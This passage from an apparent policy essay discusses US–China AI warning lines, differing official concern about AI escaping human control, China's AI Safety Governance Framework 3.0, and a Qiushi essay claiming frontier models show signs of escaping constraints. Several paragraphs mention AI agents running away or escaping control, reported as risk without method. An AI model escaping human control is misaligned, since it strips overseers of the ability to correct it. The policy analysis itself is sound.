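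If one government caught the other lying, the liar's next true warning would have a high *q*. This deters lying only if a government expects to need the line again. Frequent small notices help here too, because before the first serious emergency they give each side a record of honesty that a lie would damage.

### Who fears a loss of control

In Geneva the Americans were worried about runaway AI, while the Chinese delegation considered the subject academic. This difference matters because a government that finds a loss of control far-fetched will not believe a rival that reports one.

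Chinese concern had become much more visible by the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers American researchers described. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance because AI could exceed human control. Thorbecke reports that a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls the behavior of agents "untrustworthy".

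In the Qiushi essay, Qing Yuan goes further, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November in an abridged version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

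One essay does not establish a change of policy, though some readers take it as the journal's own view. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the essay does not call for slower development. It is modelled on a speech Xi gave in July, in which he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道*, 2026). Beijing wants both speed and control, much as Bessent does.

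Still, the positions of 2024 have partly reversed. The Party's leading journal has warned that AI could threaten human survival, while Trump told reporters in September that he was not worried at all about AI causing human extinction. Neither government has a single view, and opinions now differ more within each capital than between the two. Many American researchers and some of Trump's own officials are more concerned than he is.

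A warning line only requires both sides to consider an accident possible. A Chinese official who has read in Qiushi that models may escape their constraints has less reason to dismiss an American message that one has just escaped. In Washington, the people receiving a Chinese report of a runaway agent might dismiss it because they have spent a year hearing that Chinese AI companies are thieves and that warnings about AI are exaggerated.
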